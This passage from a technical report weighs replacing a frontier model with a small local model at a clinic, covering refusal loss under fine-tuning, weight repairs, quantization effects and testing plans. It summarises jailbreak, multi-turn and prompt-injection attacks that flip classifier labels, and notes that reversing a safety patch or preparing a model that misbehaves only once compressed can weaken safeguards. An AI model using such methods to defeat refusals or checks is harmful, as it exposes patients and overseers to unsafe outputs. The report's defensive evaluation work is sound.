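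In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only on refusals. They paired about 7,000 dangerous prompts on suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence with 14 answers written by hand. Each answer declines supportively, suggests a calming or self-help step, points to professional help and closes kindly. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, is too large to count as small in this report.

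Fine-tuning can improve refusals as well as weaken them. Before fine-tuning, one model complied with 17.1 per cent of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a test covering 44 kinds of harm. Afterwards it complied with none, even when the requests were reworded in 19 different ways. It also refused fewer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with the rate falling from 13.2 to 3.6 per cent.

But on XSTest, which pairs those harmless prompts with unsafe ones in similar wording, refusals of the unsafe prompts fell from 59 to 17 per cent. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse well mainly in the five areas it trained on. The two tests' results may also differ because their judges score replies differently. A reply that offers a helpline without saying no could count as non-compliance on one test and as a failure to refuse on the other.

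The trained model also overused its template, sometimes treating factual questions as crises or mistaking victims or witnesses for people planning harm. A clinic that copied a handful of approved refusals across thousands of training examples could expect the same errors. It would do better to collect fewer examples with more varied answers.

### Limits on what training can change

A developer who controls the training can penalise the model for moving away from the base model's answers. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities are from the old ones:

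L = L_task + β KL(p_base ‖ p_new)

A larger penalty weight β keeps the model closer to the base model. When Jung and colleagues added such a penalty to two other selection methods, drift fell, but accuracy on the target task generally fell too. Qi and colleagues used a narrower penalty with Llama 2, applying it only to changes in the first few tokens, which leaves the rest of the answer freer to change.

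Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalise changes to the model's internal activity instead. Their method freezes all the base model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers. Before training, it finds a few directions in the base model's activations that are linked to refusal. If h is an activation before the edit, h̃ is the same activation afterwards, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions, the training loss is

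L = L_task + λ ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

averaged over the edited positions. The modules can change anything else about the activation without paying the penalty.

RefusalGuard was tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on medical exam questions. With ordinary LoRA, 33 to 38 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the test set, compared with 4.0 to 5.2 per cent with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the medical questions was 79.2 per cent with LoRA and 77.5 per cent with RefusalGuard.

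That comparison changes two things at once, since LoRA adjusts weights and RefusalGuard edits activations. A separate series of runs varies only the weight of the penalty, λ. With λ at zero, 41 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 12 per cent at 0.1 and 7 per cent at 0.5, while the usefulness score fell from 78.1 to 77.2 and then 74.9. The penalty therefore provides most of the protection, and a moderate setting reduces usefulness only slightly.

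For a clinic, the safety gain looks worth the loss of 1.7 points of exam accuracy, but Asif and Amiri used general harmful requests rather than medical ones and did not test whether the model refused more harmless requests. A model that refused to answer worried parents' questions about doses would still score very well on their safety tests.

### The conflict over Vaccine

Some methods meant to protect safety behaviour may weaken it. Vaccine slightly disturbs a model's internal representations during training so that the model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Seth and colleagues include it in SafeTune, their software library for measuring and repairing drift, and name "SafeGrad/Vaccine" among their best results. After legal training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 93.6 per cent of harmful requests with this defence and 51.9 per cent without it.

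*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports nearly the reverse. After medical training, 99 per cent of attacks succeeded with Vaccine and 14 per cent with no defence. After financial training, the figures were 94 and 81 per cent. This paper counts successful attacks and the other study counts refusals, but that difference alone can hardly explain such a gap.

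The good results most likely come from SafeGrad, not Vaccine. These are separate techniques. SafeTune's text joins their names, but its results table labels the column only "SafeGrad", so Vaccine may have no score of its own in that comparison. SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety training, so every step uses a safety signal.

Vaccine is meant for the safety-training stage, where the data includes dangerous requests and the disturbance imitates damage to the model's refusals. On harmless medical questions, the disturbance instead follows the gradient of the medical task. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, this pushes the model's representations towards harmful behaviour. SafeTune's sample code also runs Vaccine on ordinary task data, so if that paper is right, it should have the same fault. This is another reason to doubt that Vaccine produced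 the good results.

The choice of subject may also have contributed. SafeTune's published comparison of this defence covers maths, law and code, while the worst results in the ICML paper come from medicine and finance. Running Vaccine alone on both teams' data, with the same base model and judge, would settle the question. Both teams got poor results from another method, SAP. Seth and colleagues found that it barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and in the ICML paper it made medical training somewhat less safe, with 21.5 per cent of attacks succeeding.

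The ICML paper's own method finds the small disturbances that move the model's answers furthest from those of a frozen, safety-trained copy, and trains the model to resist them. It also penalises changes in the layers most prone to damage. Attack success was 4.0 per cent after medical training and 2.0 per cent after financial training, both below the 4.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. These are strong results, but they come from the team that designed the method. Until someone resolves the conflict, a clinic should not use Vaccine on harmless data, and it should compare any defence with plain fine-tuning before trusting it.

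### Adding a safety vector

If the model is already finished, a developer can sometimes repair its weights in seconds without training it again. The simplest repair adds a safety vector. The developer takes a copy of the base model and gives it extra safety training, then subtracts the base model's weights from the copy's. The difference records what the extra training changed. The developer adds a fraction α of it to the fine-tuned model:

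θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base)

Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.520 in the safer copy and 0.470 in the clinic's model. The safer copy differs from the base model by 0.020, so with α at 0.5, the repaired weight is 0.470 + 0.5 × 0.020 = 0.480. The three models must have the same architecture, and the clinic's model must be fine-tuned from that base model, or adding the difference will do little to restore safety behaviour.

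A clinic could easily choose the wrong α. When Seth and colleagues added a full-strength vector to their 3-billion-parameter medical model, refusals fell to 13.5 per cent and its score on four-option medical questions fell to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The repair helped when α was 0.2. The table compares the repair at that setting with two more selective repairs of the same model. The first two results columns show refusals of harmful requests, and all figures are percentages.

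| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMerge | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

RESTA, a variant of the safety vector, did more harm than good here. SafeMerge blends in the safer weights only in layers that fine-tuning has moved away from the directions linked to safety. It took 4.3 seconds and did not reduce medical accuracy, but recovered only about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench.

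One test question was how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without the withdrawal being logged. The fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the SafeMerge version refused plainly. A score that counts only harmful answers would not show that improvement.

### SafeLoRA's projection

SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits the LoRA update instead of adding something to it. It works on one layer at a time and needs an aligned model and an unaligned one, usually the instruction-trained release and the pretrained model behind it. The developer subtracts their weights in the layer:

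V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The developer then builds a matrix that picks out the directions in V:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying the LoRA update BA by C gives CBA, which is roughly the part of the update that lies along those directions. (It is not an exact projection, because C gives more weight to the directions that changed most.)

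The program next calculates the cosine similarity between BA and CBA, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the layer stays as it is. If it is below, the program replaces the update, and the layer's weights become

W′ = W + CBA

A high threshold changes more layers and risks losing more of what the model learned. The method also assumes that the directions in V are mostly about safety, which Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments give good reason to doubt. Still, it can work well in practice. Seth and colleagues found that SafeLoRA raised a maths-trained Llama model's maths score by about 9 points over the unrepaired version. Since SafeLoRA mostly removes parts of the update, some of what the maths training changed had probably been hurting the model's maths performance.

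### Four damaged models

Seth and colleagues also compared three kinds of treatment on four fine-tuned Llama models: the safety vector, unlearning and SafeGrad. The safety vector and unlearning both start from the damaged model. Unlearning trains the model away from a set of harmful answers while using a second set to preserve what it should keep. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the base model with its defence active. The table shows the average refusal rate, in per cent, over seven sets of harmful requests.

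| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After | Safety vector | SafeGrad | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 8 billion, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| 8 billion, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| 3 billion, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

All three treatments raised refusals in every model. The safety vector was enough for the slightly damaged model, but it left the other three below their starting refusal level. SafeGrad and unlearning did better on those three but took hours of training.

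Nine of the 12 treated models refused more requests than the original model did before fine-tuning. They may have become safer, or they may refuse more of everything. The comparison can't distinguish the two because it gives no refusal rates for harmless requests. A clinic that chose the model scoring 99.1 per cent in this table could find that it also refuses harmless questions, such as those about paracetamol.

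Each figure also comes from a single run, so a difference of a few points between treatments means little. The large gains are probably real, but seven other defences applied during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed on other model families. Another repair method, SCRUB, reduced a model's maths score to zero, which a test of refusals alone would not have revealed.

### A patch made once for many models

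A clinic that downloads a model someone else fine-tuned may not have the training data or the means to make a safer copy of the base model. Han and Takahashi audited public fine-tuned models and designed a patch that a developer makes once from the base model and adds to any model derived from it.

For each layer, the program records the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction v. It then changes the weights W that write the layer's output:

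W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the part of the layer's output along direction v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged, so a λ of 0.2 increases that part by 20 per cent. Finding the directions took one or two minutes on an old data-centre GPU, and an operator can remove the patch as easily as add it.

They tested the patch on the eight small Llama models from their audit and averaged the scores for harmful requests, cyber misuse, harmless requests and general ability. Fine-tuning had lowered the average from 40.2 to 36.1, and the patch raised it to 38.4, recovering about 55 per cent of the loss. But one of the eight, Meta's pretrained model, accounts for nearly half of the loss, and three of the other seven scored worse overall with the patch.

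Resistance to harmful requests improved most, from 50.9 to 59.3, compared with 55.8 for Meta's instruction-trained model. The score for answering harmless requests fell by 2.1 points. The method worked less well on other models. It recovered 36 per cent of the overall loss on 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models and 10 per cent on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. On 27-billion-parameter Qwen models the average fell slightly, mostly because the score for harmless requests dropped by 7.6 points.

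RESTA did as well overall on the small Llama models. It gained 5.9 points on harmful requests and 1.6 on harmless ones, so a clinic worried about over-refusal might prefer it. However, it did badly on Seth and colleagues' medical model. The harmless prompts used to make the patch also affect the results. When Han and Takahashi replaced theirs with ordinary instructions, one model went from losing 4.8 points on harmless requests to gaining 1.2.

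None of these margins is very secure, because the three judge models all agreed on only 22.4 per cent of the answers, and relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn a safety gain into a loss. An attacker could also use the patch, since adding it with the opposite sign weakens refusals.

### Steering the model while it runs

Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its stored weights. The operator has to run the model on its own software because ordinary hosted services don't provide access to activations. Strong steering can also make a model much less useful. In Han and Takahashi's tests, a steering method called SafetyLock improved resistance to harmful requests by 5.8 points, but it lowered the score for harmless requests by 13.8 points and almost eliminated general ability.

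Other methods let a safer general model influence the domain model's choice of tokens, but this can make the domain model much less accurate. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) guided a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a general Qwen model, and accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent. Most of the wrong outputs contained the right answer, but the general model had kept the text going after the maths model would have stopped. A patient could similarly get the right dose followed by a paragraph that contradicts it. These methods also tend to intervene only when the domain model is unsure, so they miss harmful answers that it gives confidently.

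Gan and colleagues' alternative, CREST, takes a safety direction from a general model of any family and translates it into the domain model's activations. For each request, the domain model first writes a short trial answer. A detector scores how dangerous that answer looks, and the score determines how strongly to steer. CREST then steers only the first part of the real answer. CREST beat earlier methods by up to 22.2 per cent on safety tests. The gains came in models for code and maths, while a medical model that was already safe remained safe. Writing the trial answer adds some delay to every request.

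Restoring a model's general refusals does not guarantee that it is safe at the task it was fine-tuned for. Seth and colleagues repaired their credit model and then steered it gently in its early layers, after strong steering in later layers had made it much less useful. It then refused 97.5 per cent of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. But it refused only 8.3 per cent of discriminatory lending requests, and it still gave biased reasons in 83.3 per cent of its answers. The original model had refused the same small share of lending requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to restore.

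### Safety prompts and guard models

A safety prompt is the easiest method to try because it requires only permission to write the model's instructions. Barmina and colleagues put their whole approach to refusals into one long prompt and gave it to the untrained Qwen model. Refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent. On plainly worded SORRY-Bench requests, the prompt did no better than "You are a helpful assistant". It helped more with reworded requests, where compliance fell from 25.4 to 19.0 per cent.

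The prompt also produced better refusals than fine-tuning did. Its answers were more relevant to what the person had written, and 95 per cent pointed to outside help, compared with 65 per cent under the plain prompt. For a clinic that expects messages from people in crisis, this may matter more than a few points on a refusal test.

A separate guard model can check each message and draft reply without changing the main model, and can catch some of the harmful replies that remain after an incomplete repair. If the main model answers 28 per cent of dangerous requests, as the SafeMerge version did on HarmBench, and the guard misses 30 per cent of those answers (an illustrative figure), 8.4 per cent of the requests get a harmful reply. The real share would probably be higher, because a disguised request that gets past one model is likely to get past the other.

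### Choosing by access

A clinic that trains its own reply-drafting model should start with its data, because every later method repairs damage that better examples might have prevented. It could mix in varied safety examples and train with LoRA, then try SafeMerge if refusals have still fallen. Either way, it should put a guard around the model. It also has to measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how accurately it does its job.

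| What the developer has | What to try first | Main risk to test for |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Remove bad examples and mix in varied safety examples | Refusals that work only on familiar subjects |
| The data and control of training | Also add a penalty such as RefusalGuard's | Lost accuracy, or a defence that makes the model less safe |
| Finished weights, the base model and a safer copy of it | SafeMerge or a weak safety vector, then unlearning if that fails | Over-refusal, and damage from too strong a repair |
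| Finished weights and the base model only | Han and Takahashi's patch | Over-refusal, and little benefit in larger models |
| Finished weights without the base model | Steering with a direction from another model, as in CREST | Lost ability and slower answers |
| Access through a hosted service only | A safety prompt and a guard model | Over-refusal and disguised requests |

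## Small size, compression and the loss of hosted safeguards

Even if fine-tuning does no damage, a small local model may be less safe than a hosted frontier model. Its base model may have had weak safety training, storing its weights at 4-bit precision can change which requests it refuses, and it runs without the protections that frontier providers put around their own models.

### Size or effort

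*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of small models' resistance to jailbreaks. The March 2025 version covered 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters and eight kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate was above 40 per cent for 47.6 per cent of the models. Undisguised harmful requests succeeded more than half the time with 38.1 per cent of the models. In a later version with 59 models and 12 kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was above 40 per cent for 36 models.

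The later version also describes a test in which the team compressed four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to 4 bits, installed them on an Android phone and typed in harmful requests. The models still gave harmful answers, but the team reports no rates, so the test shows only that running on a phone does not remove the problem.

Many of those models are now old, but newer ones differ just as widely. *SafeTune* (2026), which is unrelated to Seth and colleagues' repair library of the same name, tested four models of about 1 billion parameters on 137 harmful requests. Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers to 74.5 per cent of them and Gemma 3 to 54.0 per cent, while Llama 3.2 and a DeepSeek-R1 model both stayed below 8 per cent. The small differences in size can't explain so large a gap. The choice of test might explain some of it, because the same Gemma and Llama models were almost level on Wang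 and colleagues' undisguised requests, at 22.9 and 21.4 per cent.

Comparisons across model sizes also suggest that size alone is a poor guide to safety. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave harmful answers to none of 73 prompts and the 70-billion-parameter version to 8.2 per cent, though their confidence intervals overlapped. AceGPT, with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 50.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's size and its average vulnerability (0.11, where 1 is perfect). Larger models did worse on two kinds of attack, probably because they understood the disguised request better. Some of the weakest models resisted complicated attacks only because they could not follow them, so a more capable replacement may lose that resistance.

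Size is still relevant, though. Two StableLM models with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 61 and 76 per cent of undisguised requests, while a related model with 12 billion parameters complied with 19 per cent. Nakao and Takemoto also found that larger open models were safer when acting as hospital robots.

The best evidence that the developer's effort matters comes from models of the same size that were trained differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time against the DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned from a larger model's reasoning. Two other models of that size learned from the same family of teachers, but their training included reasoning about safety, and attacks on them succeeded 6.7 and 1.6 per cent of the time. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports large gains from automated safety training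 in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, though these models started from a low point because the researchers had first removed their existing safety training.

A small model can therefore learn to refuse, and the clinic should choose its base model partly on how well it refuses. Testing with single messages isn't enough to make that choice. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested recent open models, and single-message attacks succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time on four of them. When the attacker spread the request over several turns, with a monitor running, the success rates were 5.0 per cent for OLMo 3.1, 21.0 for Gemma 4, 34.9 for Qwen 3.6 and 75.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Multi-turn attacks matter more for a chat service than for a tool that drafts one reply to one message.

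All of this evidence compares open models with one another. The largest models Wang and colleagues compared had 12 and 14 billion parameters, so the clinic can't use their results to judge how far a good small model falls short of a frontier model.

### How 4-bit storage changes refusals

Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves 16 possible values for it, so nearly every weight changes slightly, and so does the probability of every token the model might write. Most answers stay the same because the model's first choice is much more likely than its second, but a borderline refusal may change. Suppose the model gives a refusing opening a probability of 51 per cent and a compliant one 49 per cent. A shift of two percentage points towards compliance makes the compliant opening more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

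Accuracy can stay nearly the same through many such changes, because new errors and new corrections cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured this in reward models, which score other models' answers. Compressing a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model to 4 bits changed 3.99 per cent of its decisions, but its accuracy changed by only 0.03 percentage points. At those rates, the clinic's sorter would label 798 messages a day differently, while the number of correct labels would change by six.

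Compression can greatly reduce a model's refusals without any visible loss of quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 versions of six models, most of them compressed. In nine versions, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In six versions that used Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points, as scored by a judge model.

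The average effect may be much smaller than those extremes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed eight models of under 2 billion parameters to 4 bits. After correcting the automatic scores against human labels, they found that compression raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points on average. The improved version of a program that searched for refusal phrases measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals. The first version had found only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, partly because one family of models used a different apostrophe character. By the improved program's count, one model's non-refusal rate still rose by 18.5 points, so a clinic could choose a model that compression affects far more than average.

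Nor does compression always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies:

- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the test had started for it. The rate rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent according to the judge model, and human labels gave a larger but much less certain rise.
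- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreaks instead of 45.0 per cent. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that compressed Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks slightly better than the originals.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, so that the compressed model is W + E. Kaya built further models of the form

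W + aE

with a set to −1, ½ and 2. The change in behaviour grew almost in proportion to a, and its estimated direction reversed when a was negative. Shuffled or random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The outcome therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a particular copy. At a = ½, the Llama model's compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points, although a standard check of text quality would probably have missed the difference.

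The clinic therefore has to test the compressed model in the exact form it will install. Good results for the original model or another 4-bit copy don't carry over. Smaller changes can also alter a model's choices. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that, in models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters that choose from fixed options, merging a LoRA update into the main weights changed about half a per cent of the top choices. Storing the models at 8 bits changed about 1 per cent, with almost no effect on accuracy.

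Eight bits is the more cautious setting if memory allows, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant shift in refusals. But Abbas and colleagues found a fault in one common 8-bit method: a model's answer to one item could depend on which other items the computer processed at the same time. In the clinic, a message about chest pain could get a different label depending on which other messages had just arrived. The 4-bit format they tested did not have this fault.

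Compression can also hide sabotage. Kaya cites work showing that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. If a clinic tested only the full-precision download, its tests would miss the bad behaviour.

### What the host runs outside the model

The table shows what happens to the safeguards a frontier provider runs outside the model when the model moves to the clinic's own server or a patient's phone.

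| Safeguard | Hosted frontier model | Clinic's server | Patient's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that check inputs and outputs | The host runs them on its own machines | The clinic must install and test its own | They compete for memory, and the owner can remove them |
| Account monitoring | The host can spot repeated attempts and suspend the account | The clinic can review its own logs | Nobody sees the attempts |
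| Rapid fixes | One change protects every customer | The clinic must hear of the problem and install the fix | The fix waits for an update that some people never install |
| Withdrawal | The host can switch off a dangerous version | The clinic can switch off its own copy | Old copies keep working |

The clinic's server keeps more of this protection than the phone does, if someone at the clinic does the work. Even a small guard model may not fit on a phone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3-1B needed 2.9 gigabytes of extra memory, more than an app can count on having on many phones. The guard model roughly halved the success of most attacks but barely affected one of the strongest.

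Monitoring matters because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), four of five safety-trained models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When the researchers repeated the requests, all five models gave harmful answers to a growing share of them. A host can notice an account that sends the same dangerous request a thousand times, but the maker of an offline phone app has no way to see this.

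How much this loss matters depends on the user. Someone determined to misuse a local model can disable the safeguards around it, as *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out, or remove the safety training from the weights. That person could also download a different open model, so the clinic's app adds little to the danger. The safeguards do more for a patient in crisis, who may ask a dangerous question but isn't trying to get around them.

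### What local use gains

When a host changes its model or filters, the change may block a new attack, but it may also affect how the system treats ordinary messages, and the clinic may learn of this only from its nurses. A local model avoids this problem because it stays as the clinic tested it. However, its faults also remain, and an attacker with a copy of the same weights can test attacks in private until one works.

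The local sorter also keeps running during a provider outage. However, the clinic's own server can fail, and a small clinic may take longer to repair it than the provider would take to restore its service.

A narrow local model often has fewer tools and permissions as well. If the sorter can't send emails, open records or order drugs, someone who manipulates it can't make it do those things. This benefit comes from the limited permissions, so the clinic could also get it by using a hosted model without tools. Some local models lack it. Wang and colleagues warn that models on phones often have tools closely tied to the operating system, so a successful jailbreak could compromise the whole device.

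### A model with one fixed output

Most of the results above hardly apply to the clinic's sorter, because it can only output one of two labels. As long as the software enforces that limit, this is a good reason to prefer a sorter to a model that writes replies.

But an attacker can still manipulate which label a model chooses. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, planted notes in news articles to make five hosted systems file the articles under the wrong topic. Three of the systems were general language models, and two were decision models built only to choose between options. Restricting the systems to permitted labels would not have prevented the misfiling.

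The team also tested a common safeguard that sends an item to a person when the model's confidence is low. They set it to flag about 5 per cent of untouched articles. The table gives percentages from their larger test on news.

| System | Labels changed by a plain note | Labels changed by a stronger note | Share of the stronger note's changes that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65 | 100 | 95 |
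| Kimi K3 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30 | 100 | 99 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1 | 75 | 77 |
| Jev 1.14 | 10 | 16 | 59 |

The alarm fails even though the model is usually less confident in manipulated answers than in normal ones. The model is almost certain of most normal answers, so an alarm that may flag only 5 per cent of them has to be limited to the least confident answers, and many manipulated answers are above that confidence threshold.

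These systems were hosted, so hosting does not solve the problem. The decision models did better than the general ones, which is mildly encouraging for a clinic with its own narrow model, but Yao and colleagues did not test a locally fine-tuned classifier. A plain classifier like RoBERTa has not learned to follow instructions, so it is probably harder to fool this way, though unusual wording might still mislead it.

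As a defence, asking a second general model did almost nothing, because the stronger note worked on it too. Using Jev 1.14 as the second system stopped nearly nine in ten of the changes on two of the general models. When the developer used the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, to give clear rules that the text was only data to classify, the stronger note's success rate fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. On one model, placing the same rules after the question left the success rate at 33 per cent. Renaming the labels is less dependable. *Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) tested this with nine model set-ups, and alternative labels with a similar meaning beat the original ones on average in only three.

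At the clinic, the person most likely to manipulate the model is a patient who wants a quicker answer. If 100 patients a day got their messages marked urgent this way, the nurses would have 100 false alarms on top of the 990 in the original example, which would be a manageable nuisance. A planted instruction that made the model mark a real emergency as routine would be far worse. Few patients would write one, but a patient could paste in text that contains one, or someone else who controls the patient's account could send one.

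Content screening and security monitoring are much more exposed, because the person who writes the input often wants it labeled harmless. Each time they succeed, a threat or an intrusion gets through.

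## Testing and approving the replacement

Before a clinic replaces a frontier model, it should write down the harms it wants to avoid and the error rates it will accept. It then freezes the small system exactly as it will run and compares it with the base model and the frontier system in use. If the small system passes, it runs silently on live messages before the clinic releases it in stages. The clinic has to follow this order because people who set a limit after seeing the results tend to choose one the results meet.

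### Harms and limits

The nurses and physicians who handle the inbox should write the list of harms, since they know which mistakes have nearly hurt someone. The table shows illustrative limits the clinic might set. The last two rows apply only if the model drafts replies.

| Harm | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent message waits | Share of urgent messages found | At least 90 per cent, and no more than 2 points below the frontier system |
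| False alarms bury real emergencies | Share of other messages marked urgent | At most 5 per cent |
| One group of patients gets worse service | Both shares, by language and age | The same limits for every group |
| A reply helps someone hurt themselves | Share of dangerous requests answered | No higher than the base model's, and none from a list of the worst cases |
| A reply refuses an ordinary question | Share of harmless requests refused | At most 3 per cent |

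The clinic should date and sign this table and report every limit the system fails to meet. In their study of Korean answers, Nikkumbh and colleagues similarly registered their main predictions before the last two of their three training runs, and published the failed checks along with the rest.

### A credit model that general tests would have passed

The credit model that Seth and colleagues repaired and steered shows why the clinic needs its own list of harms. They had fine-tuned it on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. They tested it with general harmful requests and with prompts designed to draw it into unfair lending, and counted how often its answers cited a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, as a reason. The first three results columns are percentages.

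| Version | General harmful requests refused | Unfair lending requests refused | Answers with biased reasons | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5 | 8.3 | 66.7 | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.524 |
| After repair | 93.5 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 0.622 |

A bank that measured only general refusals and decision quality would have seen safety fall by 4 points and usefulness rise by a large margin, and would probably have approved the model. After the repair, both measures were better than before fine-tuning, but more than 90% of answers still gave biased reasons.

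The base model was already unfit for the job. It refused only one in 12 unfair requests and gave biased reasons two-thirds of the time. A bank that required the fine-tuned model to be no worse than the base model would therefore have set a very low standard.

The percentages in the lending results are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test used only 24 prompts. If so, the fall in refusals from two to none could easily be chance. The rise in biased reasons, from 16 answers to 23, is much harder to explain by chance. A bank would want several hundred prompts before relying on either figure.

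General safety tests cover topics such as bombs and malware. A clinic's patients are more likely to ask whether to double the next insulin dose after missing one, and someone posing as a patient might ask when his former wife has her next appointment. The clinic's staff have to write test requests like these themselves.

### Freezing both systems

The clinic has to test the same system it will install, with the same weights, compression format, prompt, label wording, threshold for "urgent", any guard model, and version of the software that runs them. Two 4-bit copies of one model can refuse different requests, so the clinic should record a digital fingerprint of the weight file and check it at installation. SafeTune, a software library by Seth and colleagues, includes a tool that bundles a model into a numbered version, releases it only if it meets set safety thresholds, and lets the operator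 return to an earlier version.

Testers should run the base model with the same prompt and compression as the fine-tuned one, so that any difference comes from the fine-tuning. The developer's published results for the base model cannot replace this comparison, given the unpredictable changes Khan and colleagues found across 100 models.

The clinic can't stop the frontier system from changing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models without changing their names. The clinic should therefore run both systems on the same messages during the same weeks. It can also send the frontier system a fixed set of, say, 500 invented messages every week. If many of the labels change, the model behind the name has probably changed, and the clinic has to restart the comparison.

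### How many urgent messages the test needs

Some mistakes are so serious that the clinic will want to see none at all in testing. Suppose the small model catches every one of n messages about an overdose. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

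p ≈ 3 / n

The clinic therefore needs about 300 overdose messages without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. A perfect score on 30 messages shows only that it is below about 10 per cent. The credit model was apparently tested on 24 prompts. With no refusals on those prompts, its true refusal rate could still be about 12 per cent, which is higher than the rate before fine-tuning.

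This test is hard to pass. A model that misses one overdose message in 200 has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a miss. The clinic could allow one miss, but would then need about 475 messages. If five overdose messages arrive each day, collecting 300 takes two months.

For urgent messages in general, the clinic runs the non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points, so the lower confidence bound for the difference in sensitivity has to lie above −0.02. Suppose that both systems really find 95 per cent of urgent messages, and let SE be the standard error of the measured difference, meaning how much it typically varies from one sample to another. In a one-sided 5 per cent test, the lower bound is the measured difference minus 1.645 SE. The clinic also wants 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance that an equally good replacement passes. When the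 true difference is zero, the measured difference is above −0.842 SE 80 per cent of the time. The test therefore needs

0.842 SE + 1.645 SE = 0.02

SE = 0.02 / 2.487 ≈ 0.008

If each system judges its own set of n urgent messages, each measured sensitivity has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 / n. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

SE² = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / n = 0.095 / n

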